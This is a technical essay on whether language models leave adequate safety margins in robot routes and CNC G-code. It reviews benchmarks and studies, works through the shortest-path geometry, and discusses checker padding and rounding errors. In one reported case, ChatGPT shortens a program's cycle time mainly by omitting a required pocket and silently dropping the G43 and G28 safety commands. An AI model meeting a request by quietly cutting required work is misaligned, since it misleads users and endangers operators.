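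A side experiment by Bae and colleagues comes closer to measuring near misses. At each decision, they had a vision-language-action model, π0.5-OpenTau, generate 4, 8 or 16 possible continuations of up to five seconds from the same starting state, differing only in random noise. The continuations typically lay about 0.1 m apart. In 8 to 14 per cent of decisions, some hit an obstacle and others missed, so the noise alone determined whether the robot made contact. That wouldn't happen if the robot had half a metre to spare. This is the study's best evidence of paths that succeed by a small distance, although the model does not output written paths.

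### Does the robot fit?

*Evaluating Zero-Shot Egocentric Waypoint Decision-Making in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) introduced a benchmark called EgoPathBench and tested frontier models on it. The model receives one picture from a robot's point of view, with numbered points on it, and returns a list of points that should lead to a target. The pictures come from three-dimensional scans of real rooms, so software can check every segment of the route against the room's geometry.

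One task treats the robot as a point. Another uses the same picture and target but tells the model that the robot is 0.6 m in diameter, and a segment is legal only if the whole corridor the robot sweeps is free. GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, returned entirely legal routes for 72.5 per cent of the questions with a point robot and 41.1 per cent of those with the wide robot. Across all ten models, the figure fell from 49.4 to 8.4 per cent. Even for the wide robot, 91.1 per cent of first segments were legal, and most failures came later in the route.

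Zhao and colleagues then took 50 of GPT-6 Astra's plans and asked the model about each segment separately.

| Segment | Model judged it legal | Model judged it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal (318) | 308 | 10 |
| Illegal (59) | 38 | 21 |

The model mostly erred by calling illegal segments legal. It correctly identified 97 per cent of legal segments but only 36 per cent of illegal ones. Its overall accuracy was 87 per cent, slightly above the 84 per cent it would have scored by answering "legal" every time. The sample makes the model look somewhat worse than it is, because all the segments came from its own plans and the illegal ones therefore contain the kind of obstruction it tends to overlook.

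When asked about the segments separately, GPT-6 Astra judged every one correctly in 23 of the 50 plans, but 18 of those plans still failed. Eight included a segment that the model had judged illegal. The other ten were legal but stopped in the wrong place, so their failures were unrelated to clearance.

These results concern routes that would collide even if the robot followed them exactly. A segment that takes the robot's edge 1 mm from a table leg counts as legal, just as one with a metre to spare does. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model allows for the robot's width, the first step in working out a clearance, but not whether it adds a margin for error.

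People also found the task hard. On ten questions with the wide robot, a human and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on three. The human did better on the other two route-planning tasks, by 7 to 5 and 4 to 2. When four people only had to judge whether 40 given paths were passable, they were right 87.5 per cent of the time overall and 84 per cent of the time on the impassable paths. So a single picture is usually enough to spot a path that is too narrow, and people are much better at spotting one than at planning a whole route that avoids the problem.

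### Routes longer than a classical planner's

*FM-Planner* (Xiao, Tsao and colleagues, 2025) found that many routes written by language models were longer than the near-shortest routes they would produce if they always cut corners. The study gave eight models the coordinates of a start, a goal and some box-shaped obstacles, and had a simulated drone fly the resulting waypoints. The table shows four of the models beside A*. Success means reaching the goal without a collision.

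| Planner | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3 m, 100% success | 16.1 m, 100% success |
| Qwen-2.5-coder-7B | 16.1 m, 90% | 18.2 m, 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-coder-32B | 15.4 m, 90% | 15.5 m, 80% |
| Mistral-nemo-12B | 14.8 m, 50% | 18.8 m, 60% |
| A* | 14.3 m, 100% | 15.6 m, 100% |

With three obstacles, the longest route was a fifth longer than the A* route. In a separate test that used pictures instead of coordinates, Xiao and colleagues described the paths from Microsoft Copilot as valid but "overly conservative". These results are evidence against the idea that every model produces paths close to obstacles whenever possible.

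Route lengths are weaker evidence of clearance than they appear. The software that processed the waypoints kept a 1.2 m margin around each obstacle, so it may account for part of any detour. Length is also a poor guide to safety. Mistral-nemo-12B flew the longest route in the table but failed 40% of the time. In the household robot tests, models also took longer routes and hit more things when they chose waypoints than when they wrote code.

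The A* route is also a poor standard of caution, because the algorithm looks for the shortest route. In the two-obstacle test, the start and goal were 13 m apart, with both obstacles on the straight line between them. A* could move only along the two directions of its grid, so its 14.3 m path must have gone about 0.65 m to one side and back. Each obstacle was a 1 m wide square in the grid and reached 0.5 m to that side, so the path cleared it by only about 0.15 m. A language model could take a longer route and still pass uncomfortably close. The paper also gives the simulated boxes as 2 m wide, so the path lengths may not refer to the same obstacles.

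In one of the real flights, however, obstacles stood close together near the direct route, and a fine-tuned Llama model produced what Xiao and colleagues call "aggressive waypoints along the obstacles", although its training examples all kept at least 1 m away. The drone got through, but the paper doesn't give its distance from the obstacles.

### G-code: collisions and missing commands

Tests of CNC programs are smaller and measure less. In *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*, Šket, Potočnik and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o to program one simple part, a 150 mm cube with a milled top, four drilled holes and a stepped hole in the centre. They ran the programs in Siemens' NX software. The best program from ChatGPT-3.5 drove the tool into the workpiece, followed some arcs in the wrong direction and left part of the top unmilled. ChatGPT-4o's program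 produced the correct part.

Šket and colleagues also planted three errors in a working program: a missing command to start the spindle, a rapid move (G00) in place of a cutting move (G01), and a spindle speed a hundred times too high. ChatGPT-3.5 reported no errors, while ChatGPT-4o found and corrected all three. The misplaced rapid move would have driven the tool into metal at full speed, so ChatGPT-4o did recognise one serious collision. But the simulation gave no distances, and a simple block machined from above has few places where the cutter must pass close to an obstacle. The test shows a large improvement between two models that are now old, but it doesn't measure how much clearance either would leave beside a clamp.

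In *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca took a program that came from CAM software and ran on a real Haas mill, and asked a version of ChatGPT from late 2024 or early 2025 to rewrite it for better quality and a shorter cycle time. The prompt set no limits on what the model could change. The new program cut the machining time from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds, but 45 of the 54 seconds saved came from leaving out a pocket that the part needed.

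The rewrite also dropped two safety-related commands, G43 and G28. G43 makes the controller allow for the length of the tool. Without it, the controller may position the spindle as if the tool had no length, so a command to stop a 120 mm tool 5 mm above the part could send its tip 115 mm below the surface. G28 returns the machine to a reference position, usually well clear of the part. Without it, the next move starts wherever the tool stopped, which could be lower than the top of a clamp. The researchers restored G43 before cutting because the tool would otherwise have broken.

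A missing G43 causes a gross error that no ordinary margin would cover, so this failure is different from the one Lee describes. In the same program, ChatGPT made a less conspicuous change that is closer to Lee's case, raising the feed rates by 20 to 50 per cent, up to a maximum of 3,000 mm/min. Corner rounding grows with the square of the speed, so on the small mill modelled earlier, going from 2,000 to 3,000 mm/min would increase the rounding at a right angle from 0.4 to 0.9 mm. A path can thus lose its margin even if its coordinates stay the same, because the error bound has grown. *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* reports surface finish, dimensions and times, but no clearances.

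Newer models do much better on the shape of the part. In *MillBill*, the agent using Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that the software could score for all 100 parts, compared with 99 for GPT-6 Astra and 82 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen failed on the rest because of errors such as wrong arcs and skipped operations. The agents received the shapes of the part and the raw stock, the material, the tolerance, the machine's specifications, the coordinate convention and a list of tools, but no clamps to keep clear of. A program that is right for the part can still cause a crash if someone has changed the fixtures or the size of the stock, as Lee points out.

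*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes an informal test that checked for one allowance the models had to add themselves. Andy, a mechanical engineer, gave several frontier models drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. The models returned lists of operations with positions, and software checked these against 30 to 50 requirements per part. The allowance was to continue turning at least 2 mm past the end of the part, so that the finished part could later be cut off the bar cleanly. Most models left this out more often than not, though Gemini was an exception. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't improve the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

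This resembles a missing safety margin, because the finished shape doesn't need the extra 2 mm and only someone thinking about the next operation would add it. But when Andy offered the same models a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for gripping it and cutting it off, every model rejected it every time. Evidently the models can reason about allowances, at least when choosing stock, but still leave one out when writing positions.

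### The distribution nobody has published

No published study appears to report the distribution of clearances in G-code written by any language model, so the claim that models tend to write zero-margin toolpaths is still only a plausible guess for machine tools.

The evidence for robots is better, but it supports a narrower claim, that models often leave out an allowance or misjudge whether the robot fits, especially while they are also writing a program or planning a whole route. Most of the measured failures are outright collisions, which an ordinary collision check would catch. The average gap Bae and colleagues measured was large, but a classical planner had helped to create it. They tested no classical planner or human driver for comparison, so even a count of close passes would not show that language models are more prone to them.

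Collision counts give a rough indication of how common near misses are. If clearances vary smoothly from run to run, some of the runs that avoid a collision must do so narrowly. Suppose clearance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, counting overlaps as negative. About 9 per cent of runs would then collide, and another 3 per cent would pass within 5 cm. On this assumption, near misses result from the same ordinary inaccuracy as collisions, and a model that collides less often will usually have fewer near misses too.

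Clearances in G-code may not follow such a smooth curve. A program that subtracts the cutter's radius correctly but adds no margin for error puts the edge of the cutter exactly on the face of the clamp. The distribution would have a spike at zero clearance, and more accurate geometry would make the spike sharper. Measuring the clearance in a few hundred collision-free toolpaths past known clamps would be enough to tell the two patterns apart.

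## Explanations for the missing margin

If language models do leave too little clearance, at least six explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies. For example, a model that gets distances wrong needs better measurements, while one that stops as soon as a checker approves its path needs a stricter checker.

### The shortest path touches the obstacle

If the only goal is to find the shortest path around an obstacle without touching it, the best path leaves as little clearance as possible.

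Suppose a round obstacle sits halfway between a start and a goal that are 2a apart. Let R be the obstacle's radius plus the tool's, so that the tool's centre must stay at least R from the obstacle's centre. The shortest allowed path runs straight to the edge of a disc of radius R around the obstacle's centre, follows that edge, and then runs straight to the goal, like a string pulled tight around the disc.

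Each straight part meets the disc at a tangent, so by Pythagoras its length is √(a² − R²). Seen from the disc's centre, the angle between the start and the point where the string first touches is arccos(R/a), and the goal side is the same. The arc covers what remains of the half-turn, π − 2·arccos(R/a), which equals 2·arcsin(R/a). The total length is therefore

L = 2√(a² − R²) + 2R·arcsin(R/a).

Adding a margin ε replaces R with R + ε. The derivative of L with respect to R is 2·arcsin(R/a), which is always positive, so any added clearance makes the path longer.

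Adding a margin makes the path only slightly longer. Suppose a 5 mm radius cutter must go around a 15 mm radius post, between two points on opposite sides, each 100 mm from the post's centre. With no margin, the cutter's centre passes 20 mm from the post's centre and the path is 204.01 mm long. A 2 mm margin raises that distance to 22 mm and the length to 204.86 mm, an increase of 0.85 mm, or 0.4 per cent. At 300 mm/min this takes an extra 0.17 seconds. Because any margin adds some length, a planner that scores paths only on length and contact will rate the path without one as better.

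A heavier penalty for contact doesn't change this, because a path that only just misses incurs no penalty. Margin becomes worthwhile once the calculation includes the chance that the machine will stray. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, as in the clamp example, and a crash is as bad as a metre of extra travel, the best path around the post leaves 0.43 mm. Making a crash a thousand times worse raises the best clearance only to 0.57 mm, so whether the calculation includes the error matters far more than exactly how heavily it penalizes a crash.

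### A simulated arm that learned to pass close

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured this effect in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. A simulated Franka Panda arm had to move its hand past two upright pillars to a goal, with at least one pillar always in the straight line from the start. The controller received the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. It could still learn roughly where they were because their nominal positions were the same in every run, although each pillar drifted at random by up to 15 mm.

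The reward always included a small penalty for each time step and another for each step spent inside a pillar. In one version, Hao added a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar. At a clearance of d millimetres, this penalty was 1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)² per step, so it rose from zero at 80 mm as the hand came closer.

Hao trained 30 controllers of each kind with pillars of radius 30 mm. The closest approach averaged 9.6 mm with the collision penalty alone and 47.9 mm with the proximity penalty. Hao then widened the pillars without retraining the controllers. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision.

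| Pillar radius | Collision penalty alone | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

At the training size, the difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance. Counting collisions only at that size would not have revealed a problem with controllers that failed two times in three when the pillars' radius was 10 mm larger.

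The proximity penalty did not make the arm adapt to wider pillars. The controller could not detect that a pillar had grown, so the arm's clearance shrank by a millimetre for each millimetre of added radius, to 22.9 mm beside the widest pillars. The extra room also lengthened the average path by 19 per cent, from 0.48 m to 0.57 m. This is a much larger increase than in the post example, because the arm kept almost 5 cm away from pillars only 6 cm wide, on a trip of about half a metre.

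Hao also tried multiplying the penalty for collisions by 25 and by 50, without the proximity penalty. The average clearance was practically unchanged at 9.9 mm with the 25-fold increase and rose, but unevenly, to 17.3 mm with the 50-fold increase. Beside the widest pillars, all 30 controllers trained with the proximity penalty still succeeded in at least half of their runs, compared with one of ten trained with the 25-fold increase and two of ten trained with the 50-fold increase.

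Giving the controllers more information didn't help either. Hao trained another 20 with the collision penalty alone and gave them each pillar's position and the distance to its surface. They still collided in 58 per cent of runs at a radius of 40 mm and 83 per cent at 55 mm. Hao suspects that a detour brought no net gain in reward, even for a controller with this information, but didn't test this. Two other learning algorithms also left only about 8 mm of clearance without the proximity penalty, so the result isn't specific to one training method.

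The theory predicts a clearance of zero, but the measured clearance was 9.6 mm. The pillars drifted, which gave the controllers some reason to keep away, but the way Hao measured clearance may matter more. Hao measured it only at the hand's position at each time step, and these controllers crossed the scene in about ten steps of roughly 49 mm. If two successive positions were both 39.6 mm from the centre of a pillar with a 30 mm radius, a straight line between them would pass within 31.1 mm of the centre, leaving a gap of 1.1 mm.

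The simulation also differs from a real machine in ways that make collisions more likely. The hand could pass through a pillar and carry on, with a collision penalty of only 0.2 per step at the default setting. Hao adopted this rule because, in early trials where a collision stopped the run, controllers without the proximity penalty ended up colliding every time. The collision rates therefore describe behaviour under this particular reward. The collision check covered only the hand.

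### Do language models minimise length?

Hao's controllers learned from a reward that penalized every step. A language model mostly learns to predict text, and its later training rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Neither stage penalizes path length unless a developer adds that penalty.

In *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), four language models planned routes for electric air taxis around Dallas and Fort Worth, with two, four or seven no-fly zones in the way. The valid routes kept an average minimum distance of 3.6 to 5.3 km from the zones, depending on the model and its tools, compared with 1.9 km for the shortest-path algorithm A*. The models' routes were only a few kilometres longer than A*'s 190 km.

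These averages overstate how much clearance the models keep by default, because in a third of the runs they were told to maximise it. In the others, they were told to minimise distance or the number of waypoints. If each instruction produced about the same number of valid plans, three of the models (o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1) would still average about 3 to 4 km with the clearance runs excluded.

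These models did not follow the edges of obstacles as a shortest-path planner does. This may be because their routes had few waypoints, rather than because the models were cautious. The routes had around four waypoints, compared with A*'s 18, and a few long straight legs can't follow the outline of a zone closely. The models also failed in other ways. Without help, GPT-5.4 produced a valid route only 37 per cent of the time.

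The shortest-path argument still applies when a language model passes its plan to software that minimises path length. In the household robot tests by Bae and colleagues, the model's program set the clearances and a separate planner produced the motion. If such a planner looks for the shortest route, any margin has to come from the clearances the model sets or from the planner enlarging the obstacles. A user can also create pressure for shorter paths by asking for a shorter cycle time. To test whether the request matters, one could give a model the same job with and without a request for speed and compare the clearances.

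### Stopping at the first pass

Many systems check a model's path and send it back for repair if it collides. If the checker only accepts or rejects, a path that clears a clamp by 0.1 mm and one that clears it by 2 mm both pass, and revision stops once a path passes. Such a check resembles Hao's collision penalty, except that the model searches during a single job instead of over thousands of training runs.

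In the clamp example, the cutter's centre has to stay below Y = 45.0 to avoid the clamp, and the error bound is 0.3 mm, so a clearance under 0.3 mm is too little. Suppose the first draft runs at Y = 45.5 and the model moves the path back by a fixed amount after each rejection. The last column shows how often the final clearance would fall below 0.3 mm if the first draft's overlap with the clamp varied at random.

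| Correction | Positions tried | Final clearance | Chance of less than 0.3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm | 45.5, 45.3, 45.1, 44.9 | 0.1 mm | 100% |
| 1 mm | 45.5, 44.5 | 0.5 mm | 30% |
| 5 mm | 45.5, 40.5 | 4.5 mm | 6% |

The loop ends at Y = 44.9, the zero-margin path from the earlier sections, when the model makes small corrections. Large corrections usually move the path further than necessary, which leaves some clearance. Yes-or-no feedback therefore causes the missing margin only if models make small corrections, and a model that prefers round numbers may not.

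More detailed feedback can make the problem worse. In Lee's proposed loop, the checker returns a box around the region where the tool and the obstacle overlap. At Y = 45.5, an unpadded check would report an overlap from Y = 50.0 to Y = 50.5. A model that moved the path by exactly that 0.5 mm would stop at Y = 45.0, with no clearance. Lee avoids this by enlarging the tool by the margin before the check. With 2.0 mm added, the overlap grows to 2.5 mm, and moving the path by that amount puts it at Y = 43.0.

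The clearance also depends on the kind of repair. Lee's sample message suggests lifting the tool before it travels sideways. A model that did this on a rapid move would probably choose a round number for the height, well above the clamp, so the clearance would have little to do with where the overlap ended. But lifting the tool doesn't help during a cut that has to pass beside the clamp.

*Navigating Motion Agents in Dynamic and Cluttered Environments through LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a loop with a similar stopping rule, in which a language model revises a path over several turns until it gets the desired result. One variant starts each new attempt where the last one got stuck, which may be right beside an obstacle.

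The flight-planning study offers weak evidence that checking can reduce clearance. When Tabrizian and colleagues asked o3-mini to maximise clearance, its valid routes averaged 5.9 km from the zones. The average fell to 5.4 km when the model could retrieve earlier plans, and to 4.5 km when the researchers also added a "coach" that reviews plans for validity and the operator's wishes. The researchers suggest that the model prioritised fixing violations over keeping its distance. However, o4-mini's clearance rose from 5.6 to 6.1 km with the same additions.

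o3-mini's decline may also reflect which routes were counted. The averages include only valid routes, and the share of its routes that were valid rose from 80 to 89 per cent with the full system. If the newly valid routes were in crowded airspace, they would lower the average even if no other route changed. The comparison also isn't a direct test of a repair loop, because the published algorithm stores the coach's reviews for later retrieval and doesn't show the same route being repaired repeatedly.

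*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports a counterexample involving an underwater vehicle with a damaged rudder. The damage raised the vehicle's minimum turning radius to about 10 m. The language model chose a radius of 12 m and halved the speed, and the plan passed all three of the solver's checks on the first attempt. A single run can't establish a tendency, but it shows that a model can leave a margin without first having a plan rejected.

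A direct test would be to move the checker's boundary by 2 mm. If the final paths cluster just inside the boundary and the cluster moves with it, the checker is setting the clearance. The first drafts should show no such cluster.

### Coordinates without reasons

A finished G-code file contains coordinates but not the calculation that produced them. A line with Y43.0, for example, doesn't show that 2.0 mm of the distance to the clamp is there for safety. *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* raises the related possibility that models are trained on G-code without the drawings and specifications that belong to it. A model trained this way could learn what programs look like without learning why their coordinates leave clearance.

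A model could still learn to leave enough clearance from programs that don't explain the reasons for it. Programs that ran successfully in real workshops presumably left enough room, and a model that imitated them closely would copy their clearances. Such a model would probably leave sensible clearances on familiar jobs and poor ones when a new clamp or cutter forces it to work out new coordinates.

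School geometry problems in the training data may contribute more to the missing margin than workshop code does. When a textbook problem involves a circle and a wall, the correct answer is usually the position where they just touch, and a student who added 2 mm for safety would lose marks. If a model treats clearing a clamp as the same kind of problem, it will allow for the cutter's radius and add no margin. One could test this by giving a model the same dimensions twice, once as a geometry exercise and once as a job for a named machine with a clamp placed by hand.

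*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough parallel. It tested agents that write code to control a robot arm, with an object nearby that the arm must not disturb. Some agents could reuse skills stored from earlier tasks in scenes without obstacles. When the object stood beside the target, GPT-6 Astra left it undisturbed in 50.6 per cent of runs without these skills and 19.4 per cent with them.

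Xu and colleagues explain that the agent replays a matching skill instead of adapting it to the obstacle. The skill's code had worked only because the space was empty, but nothing in the code recorded that. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skills, because the version with skills also used a separately trained grasping policy that had never learned to avoid obstacles. These runs also ended in contact, not near misses.

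Training on written reasoning can help. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 32,000 navigation questions whose answers included reasoning about the room's geometry. For a robot 0.6 m wide, the share of routes that were legal throughout rose from 0.3 to 34.9 per cent. But the model learned from these examples to allow only for the robot's width, not for errors in its movement. Testing whether the reasoning caused the improvement would also require training a copy of the model on the same answers without it.

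For G-code, the most direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same programs, but add comments to the programs for one copy. Beside each coordinate near an obstacle, a comment would list the obstacle's position, the tool radius and the margin. If the explanation is right, the copy trained with comments should leave more suitable clearances beside clamps it has not seen before. Until someone runs such an experiment, the explanation remains a conjecture.

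### Misjudged distances

A model may plan for enough clearance but misjudge the distance. There is direct evidence of this in robots that plan from pictures. When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra segments of its own routes, it recognised only 36 per cent of those that were too narrow or blocked.

Yet the same model did well when it only had to pick individual places where the wide robot could stand. On ten such questions, it averaged 86 per cent across suitable and unsuitable places, compared with 83 per cent for a human. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model can often judge the space around a single point. Checking the whole strip of floor between two points is harder, because the narrowest place may be anywhere along it.

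This explanation is weaker for machine tools. A G-code prompt can give the clamp's position and the cutter's radius as numbers, so the model doesn't have to estimate any distance. It can still make arithmetic mistakes or confuse the cutter's radius with its diameter. In the clamp example, using the 10 mm diameter instead of the 5 mm radius would leave the cutter 5 mm too far away, while the opposite mistake with a larger cutter would cause a crash. Neither mistake would typically leave a gap of a tenth of a millimetre.

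Errors in judging distance should also fall on both sides of the intended clearance. A model that aims for 2 mm and misses at random will sometimes leave 4 mm and sometimes collide, and only a fraction of its paths will land in the narrow band between contact and the error bound. One could test whether misjudgement is the cause by giving the model the same scene first as a picture and then as exact coordinates. If it is, most of the close passes should disappear with the coordinates. If they remain, the model has the right distance and plans paths that use almost all of it.

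### Caution that never becomes a number

A model may correctly identify that an object needs room and still leave the allowance out of its program. Bae and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B ranked obstacles almost perfectly in a separate question but much less well while writing code. The lathe plans described earlier fit this pattern too, since the models rejected bars that were too short but often left a 2 mm allowance out of their own plans.

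Bae and colleagues also found the gap inside GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model whose vision-language component stayed unchanged while the rest of the system learned to control robots. They restored some missing layers so that this component could answer in text, then asked it for clearances and speeds. Its answers had a caution score of 0.57, while the motion of the complete robot scored −0.60 on limited data. The component therefore had some knowledge of which objects need care, but the robot's motion did not reflect it.

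Xu and colleagues give an example of the same thing in a coding agent. The robot had to put a carton of orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. The agent mentioned the bottle in its reasoning, then sent the arm along the shortest line to the carton, straight through the bottle. One possible reason is that models follow an instruction less closely as a conversation gets longer, but that wouldn't explain why G-code written from a short request lacks an allowance.

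This argument has a gap when applied to machining. A model could correctly rank every object by how much room it needs, placing a baby above a bin, and still lack the figures that machining requires, such as a mill's error bound or the 0.3 mm or more that a hand-placed clamp needs. The number would then be missing because the model lacks the information, and asking for it separately would not help.

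Two prompts, given in separate conversations, would distinguish these cases. The first would ask how much clearance to leave beside a hand-placed clamp on a particular mill, and the second would ask for the program. If the model answers 2 mm but writes a path with 0.1 mm of clearance, it can produce the right figure but fails to apply it. If it answers 0.1 mm, it lacks the knowledge. The model's answer could then be added to the second prompt to see whether the program improves.

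### A preference for short programs

*CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* offers another conjecture, that training teaches models to produce short output. The pocket that ChatGPT left out was the longest block, at 31 per cent of the program. The study lists "token-minimization bias" among the causes. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes.)

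The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for a shorter cycle time, and the pocket took 28 per cent of the original cycle, so removing it satisfied the request whether or not text length influenced the model. The study also describes four added holes in the finished part, which are hard to reconcile with a simple preference for less code. It used one model and one prompt, and didn't vary program length separately from machining time.

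A program that contains a slow operation written in three lines and a quick one written in sixty could separate the two explanations. A bias toward short text should lead the model to drop the quick operation, while a bias toward saving machining time should lead it to drop the slow one.

A bias toward short programs, if models have one, would not explain a narrow gap. Y43.0 has as many characters as Y44.9, so using the safer coordinate does not lengthen the program. Such a bias would be more likely to remove a whole line, such as the one that lifts the tool before a rapid move, which would usually cause a collision.

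The shortest path around the post consists of a straight line, an arc and another straight line. A path with a single corner needs only two lines of code. If both of its segments just touch the disc, it is 204.12 mm long, 0.11 mm longer than the shortest path, and has zero clearance at the two points of contact. Moving the corner outwards would add clearance without adding a line of code, so here too the number of lines is a poor guide to clearance.

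### Comparing the explanations

These explanations predict different patterns of clearance, so measuring a set of toolpaths could rule out some of the explanations before anyone runs a separate experiment.

| Possible cause | Expected clearances | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Length costs something and only contact counts | Close to zero on the inside of bends | Measured by Hao in a simulated arm; the flight plans count against it for language models |
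| Yes-or-no feedback | Just past the checker's boundary | Follows from the geometry if corrections are small; no direct test |
| Training text without reasons | Exact contact on new set-ups, normal gaps on familiar ones | Conjecture |
| Misjudged distances | A wide spread, including many collisions | Measured for robot routes planned from pictures |
| Caution not turned into numbers | Smaller than the model recommends when asked | Measured for household robots, but not for G-code |
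| Preference for short programs | Collisions from missing moves | Conjecture |

Several causes can act on the same path. A model might leave the margin out of its formula, make an arithmetic mistake that puts the cutter into the clamp, and then, after a checker reports the overlap, move the path just far enough to remove it. The final path would have almost no clearance, and the file alone would not show which step was responsible. To find the cause, an investigator would need the first draft and every rejected version.

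For G-code with exact coordinates in the prompt, the most likely cause is a formula that includes the cutter's radius but no allowance for error. The omission could come from the training text, from the model failing to apply what it has learned, or from both. Such a formula would produce the very small gaps that Lee describes, even if the model had no preference for short paths and no difficulty interpreting images. A checker without a margin would accept such a path, and might push colliding drafts towards the same boundary.

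This account is easy to test. If the model can do the arithmetic and omits only the allowance for error, stating the error bound in the prompt and asking for a clearance at least that large should remove most of the narrow gaps. If the gaps persist, their cause is more basic than an omitted allowance.

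## Enlarging the tool or the obstacles by a safety margin

Enlarging the tool or the obstacles by the safety margin ε before checking for collisions is more dependable than stating the error bound in a prompt, which helps only if the model uses the number. If a path passes too close to an obstacle, the enlargement makes the tool and obstacle overlap, so an ordinary collision check will reject the path.

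### Adding one shape to another

The enlargement is a Minkowski sum, the same operation that gave the swept volume. Suppose, in whole millimetres along one axis, that a tool's centre visits the positions {0, 1, 2, 3} and the tool covers {−1, 0, 1} around its centre. Adding every offset to every position gives twelve sums, six of them different:

{0, 1, 2, 3} ⊕ {−1, 0, 1} = {−1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4}

A clamp at {5, 6} does not overlap this set. A required margin of 1 mm is again the set {−1, 0, 1}. Adding it to the sweep gives everything from −2 to 5, which overlaps the clamp at 5. Adding it to the clamp instead gives {4, 5, 6, 7}, which overlaps the original sweep at 4, so the path fails either way.

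The two methods agree in general. If the enlarged tool hits the obstacle, then some point p of the path, t of the tool, b of the margin and o of the obstacle satisfy

p + t + b = o, or equivalently p + t = o − b.

In the second form, the original tool hits an obstacle enlarged by the margin's reflection through the origin. A cube or ball centred on the origin is unchanged by this reflection, so the same margin can be added to either the tool or the obstacle.

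Moving t to the other side as well gives p = o − t − b, which treats the tool as a point and enlarges the obstacle by both the tool and the margin. Tomás Lozano-Pérez developed this idea into a general planning method in *Spatial Planning: A Configuration Space Approach* (1983), which Lee cites. In the clamp example, the clamp's face moves from Y = 50.0 to 45.0 to account for the cutter's radius, then to 43.0 to add a 2.0 mm margin. The planner then only has to keep a point out of the enlarged clamp.

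When a tool is lopsided, an obstacle grows by the reverse of the tool's shape. If the tool reaches 3 mm to the right of its reference point and 1 mm to the left, the obstacle grows by 3 mm on its left side and 1 mm on its right. A robot hand that turns as it moves needs a different enlarged obstacle for every angle, whereas a round cutter needs only one because its outline stays the same as it turns.

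### The clamp with a 2 mm margin

In the system Lee proposed for generating G-code, the checker tests the footprint

path ⊕ tool ⊕ B_ε,

where B_ε is a cube that extends a distance ε from its centre along each axis. At Y = 44.9, the cutter's edge reaches 49.9 mm, and a margin of 2.0 mm extends the footprint to 51.9 mm. This overlaps the clamp by 1.9 mm, so the check fails. At Y = 43.0 the footprint ends exactly at the clamp's face.

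The cube adds height too. The underside of the holder in the earlier example is at Z = 28, so it would clear a 27 mm clamp by 1 mm. With the margin, the footprint reaches down to Z = 26, so the check rejects the move.

Lee's two papers apply the margin differently, and both are incomplete. In the verification paper, Lee calls for enlarging the tool by ε, but the algorithm that compiles the program computes the sweep from only the path and the tool, without adding ε. Anyone who implemented the algorithm as written, on a fine enough grid, would approve the cut at Y = 44.9.

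The later paper on G-code generation includes the margin but uses the same enlarged footprint to record which metal the cutter has removed. Suppose a 10 mm cutter with a 2 mm margin mills a slot along Y = 20. The real walls are at Y = 15 and Y = 25, but the record places them at 13 and 27. If the next command is a rapid move back along the slot, its enlarged footprint also runs from 13 to 27, so the check passes. The cutter would travel at full speed with no clearance on either side. To avoid this, the checker should test for collisions with the enlarged footprint but remove metal from its record with the original one.

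### Cells, rounding and a missing equals sign

Both papers divide space into small cubic cells and measure ε in whole cells. Lee's verification paper defines the cube as the cells whose distance from the centre is less than ε along every axis, while the generation paper uses less than or equal to ε.

| ε | Cube defined with "<" | Cube defined with "≤" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cell, adds no margin | 27 cells, adds 1 cell on each side |
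| 2 | 27 cells, adds 1 | 125 cells, adds 2 |
| 20 | 59,319 cells, adds 19 | 68,921 cells, adds 20 |

The version with "≤" is almost certainly the intended one, because Lee describes ε as the number of cells by which to pad the tool. The difference is trivial at ε = 20, but at ε = 1 the version with "<" adds no margin. Users could also mistake ε for a length in millimetres. On a grid of 0.1 mm cells, a margin of 2.0 mm requires ε = 20. A user who entered 2 would get 0.2 mm at most, which is less than the clamp's error bound of 0.3 mm.

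Rounding also reduces the margin. Lee converts each coordinate to a cell number by rounding down. Suppose the cells are 1 mm wide, the margin is 2 cells (with "≤"), and a cutter of radius 5.9 mm travels along Y = 42.9. The radius is rounded down to 5 and the Y coordinate to 42, so the footprint with its margin ends in cell 42 + 5 + 2 = 49. The clamp starts in cell 50, so the path passes the check. The actual gap is 50 − 42.9 − 5.9 = 1.2 mm instead of the intended 2 mm.

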